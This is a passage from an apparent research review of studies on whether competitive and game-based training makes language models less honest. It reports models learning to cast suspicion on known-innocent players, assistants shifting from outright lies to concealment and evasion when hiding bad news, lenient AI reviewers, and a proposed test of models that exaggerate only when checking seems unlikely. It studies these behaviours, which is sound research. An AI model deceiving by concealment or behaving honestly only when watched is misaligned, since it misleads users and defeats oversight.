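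The results depended partly on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar traits instead of with short biographies, populist rhetoric and sales misrepresentation again rose on average. Campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

This experiment tested competition, but the audience's tastes stayed the same throughout, so exaggeration never went from being rewarded to being penalised. No model tried to please the audience without a rival, so it is hard to separate the effect of competition from the effect of trying to please. All the tests used new examples of the training tasks, so they do not show whether the models became less honest on other tasks.

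### From hidden roles to ordinary conversation

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, did test deception outside the game. They trained models on three games in which a majority tries to identify a few hidden players, such as Werewolves. Sharing information usually helps the majority, while hidden players must conceal who they are. A Qwen model first imitated winning play by stronger models, then learned from wins and losses against a team played by Gemma-3-27B.

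This second stage of training changed how the model deceived others in the games. Excluding one game, hidden players knowingly made false statements in 13% of speeches before this stage and 7% after it. The share of their speeches that cast suspicion on a player they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. Such accusations are harder to disprove than false statements about the game so far.

A similar shift appeared in dialogues where the model was an assistant with an incentive to hide bad news. Outright lies fell from 47% of dialogues to 31%, while partial lies, in which the assistant concealed something or avoided the question, rose from 27% to 45%. Together they made up about three quarters of dialogues both before and after training, so training seems to have changed how the model deceived people without making it deceive them more often.

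The ability to win by deception did not carry over to an unfamiliar opponent. After 180 updates, the model's win rate as a hidden player had risen from 52% to 74% against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against a model it had not played in training. When it played in the majority, its win rate against the unfamiliar model rose from 41% to 57%. Checking claims and coordinating votes seem to be more general skills than the deception that worked against Gemma.

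Gemma never changed during training, so this experiment does not test an adapting population either. Whether openness helped depended on the model's role. Keyu He and colleagues also tried self-play, with one model controlling both teams, but training broke down after about 90 updates. The dialogue results come from the run against Gemma.

### When the evaluator changes too

In the studies so far, the standard for success stayed fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the standard change as well. Its system keeps a growing collection of programs, each containing agents that do a task and evaluators that judge the work. A language model edits these programs to produce new ones. The model's weights stay the same, so any lasting improvement is in the code.

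The system changes evaluators in steps. During each period, called an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges every agent while the search develops challengers. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it scores higher on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as human decisions to accept or reject a paper. The system then deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator, so agents that did well under it must earn new ones.

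The researchers compared the best agents from this search with those from a search that used fixed evaluators:

| test | fixed evaluators | changing standard |
|---|---|---|
| software tasks in DeepSWE | 75.0% passed | 82.1% passed |
| programming tasks in Polyglot | 69.9% passed | 71.7% passed |
| jumping by a simulated robot, after a search based on walking | score of 0.31 | score of 0.37 |
| research papers, judged by four automated reviewers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted |
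| mathematical proofs, judged by three automated graders | 3.7 out of 7 | 4.3 out of 7 |

For the robot, the researchers changed the course instead of the evaluator, adding an obstacle that grew over time. All five searches with the changing course produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five with the original course.

The coding results are strong evidence that performance improved, because fixed tests determine whether a program works. They are weaker evidence that changing the evaluator caused the improvement, since the new system also added a code reviewer. In the two coding searches, 83% and 90% of accepted edits changed code shared by the programmer and the reviewer. Such improvements can remain useful after a particular reviewer is no longer used.

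The results for papers and proofs are less certain because one judge on each panel came from the system itself. Without that judge, the paper acceptance rates are still 44% and 26%, and the proof score is 4.0, slightly below the 4.1 of a human-designed system.

The paper-writing search also deliberately reversed a reward. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. To counter such leniency in the new system, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that each outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and matched the human decisions 80% of the time. The reversal produced a stricter standard, which the fixed examples maintained. The tests measured the quality of the agents' work and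 did not cover honesty or cooperation in other settings.

### Separating reversal from competition

None of these studies isolates the effect of a reversing reward from the effect of competition in general. The networks that learned to infer their co-players' strategies faced varied opponents, but the researchers tested them only in the prisoner's dilemma. A more direct experiment could train identical language models to write product descriptions under different conditions:

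| group | rivals | effect of exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | always raises the reward |
| B | one that never changes | always raises the reward |
| C | a changing population | always raises the reward |
| D | a changing population | raises the reward when rare and lowers it when common, because buyers start checking claims |
| E | a changing population | raises or lowers the reward at random, as often as in group D |

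Comparing A with B would show the effect of having a rival, and comparing B with C would show the effect of rivals that change. Exaggeration is rewarded less overall in D than in C, so a difference between them could reflect the weaker incentive alone. Group E is a fairer comparison with C, because exaggeration is rewarded equally often in both groups, but its success in E does not depend on how common it is.

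After training, the researchers would freeze the models and give them tasks with nothing to sell, such as reporting their own mistakes or dividing points with a partner. Some tasks should make it clear that someone will check the answer, and others should make checking seem unlikely, because a model from group D might have learned either to be honest or to exaggerate only when checking seems unlikely. The two would look the same if every test were visibly monitored.
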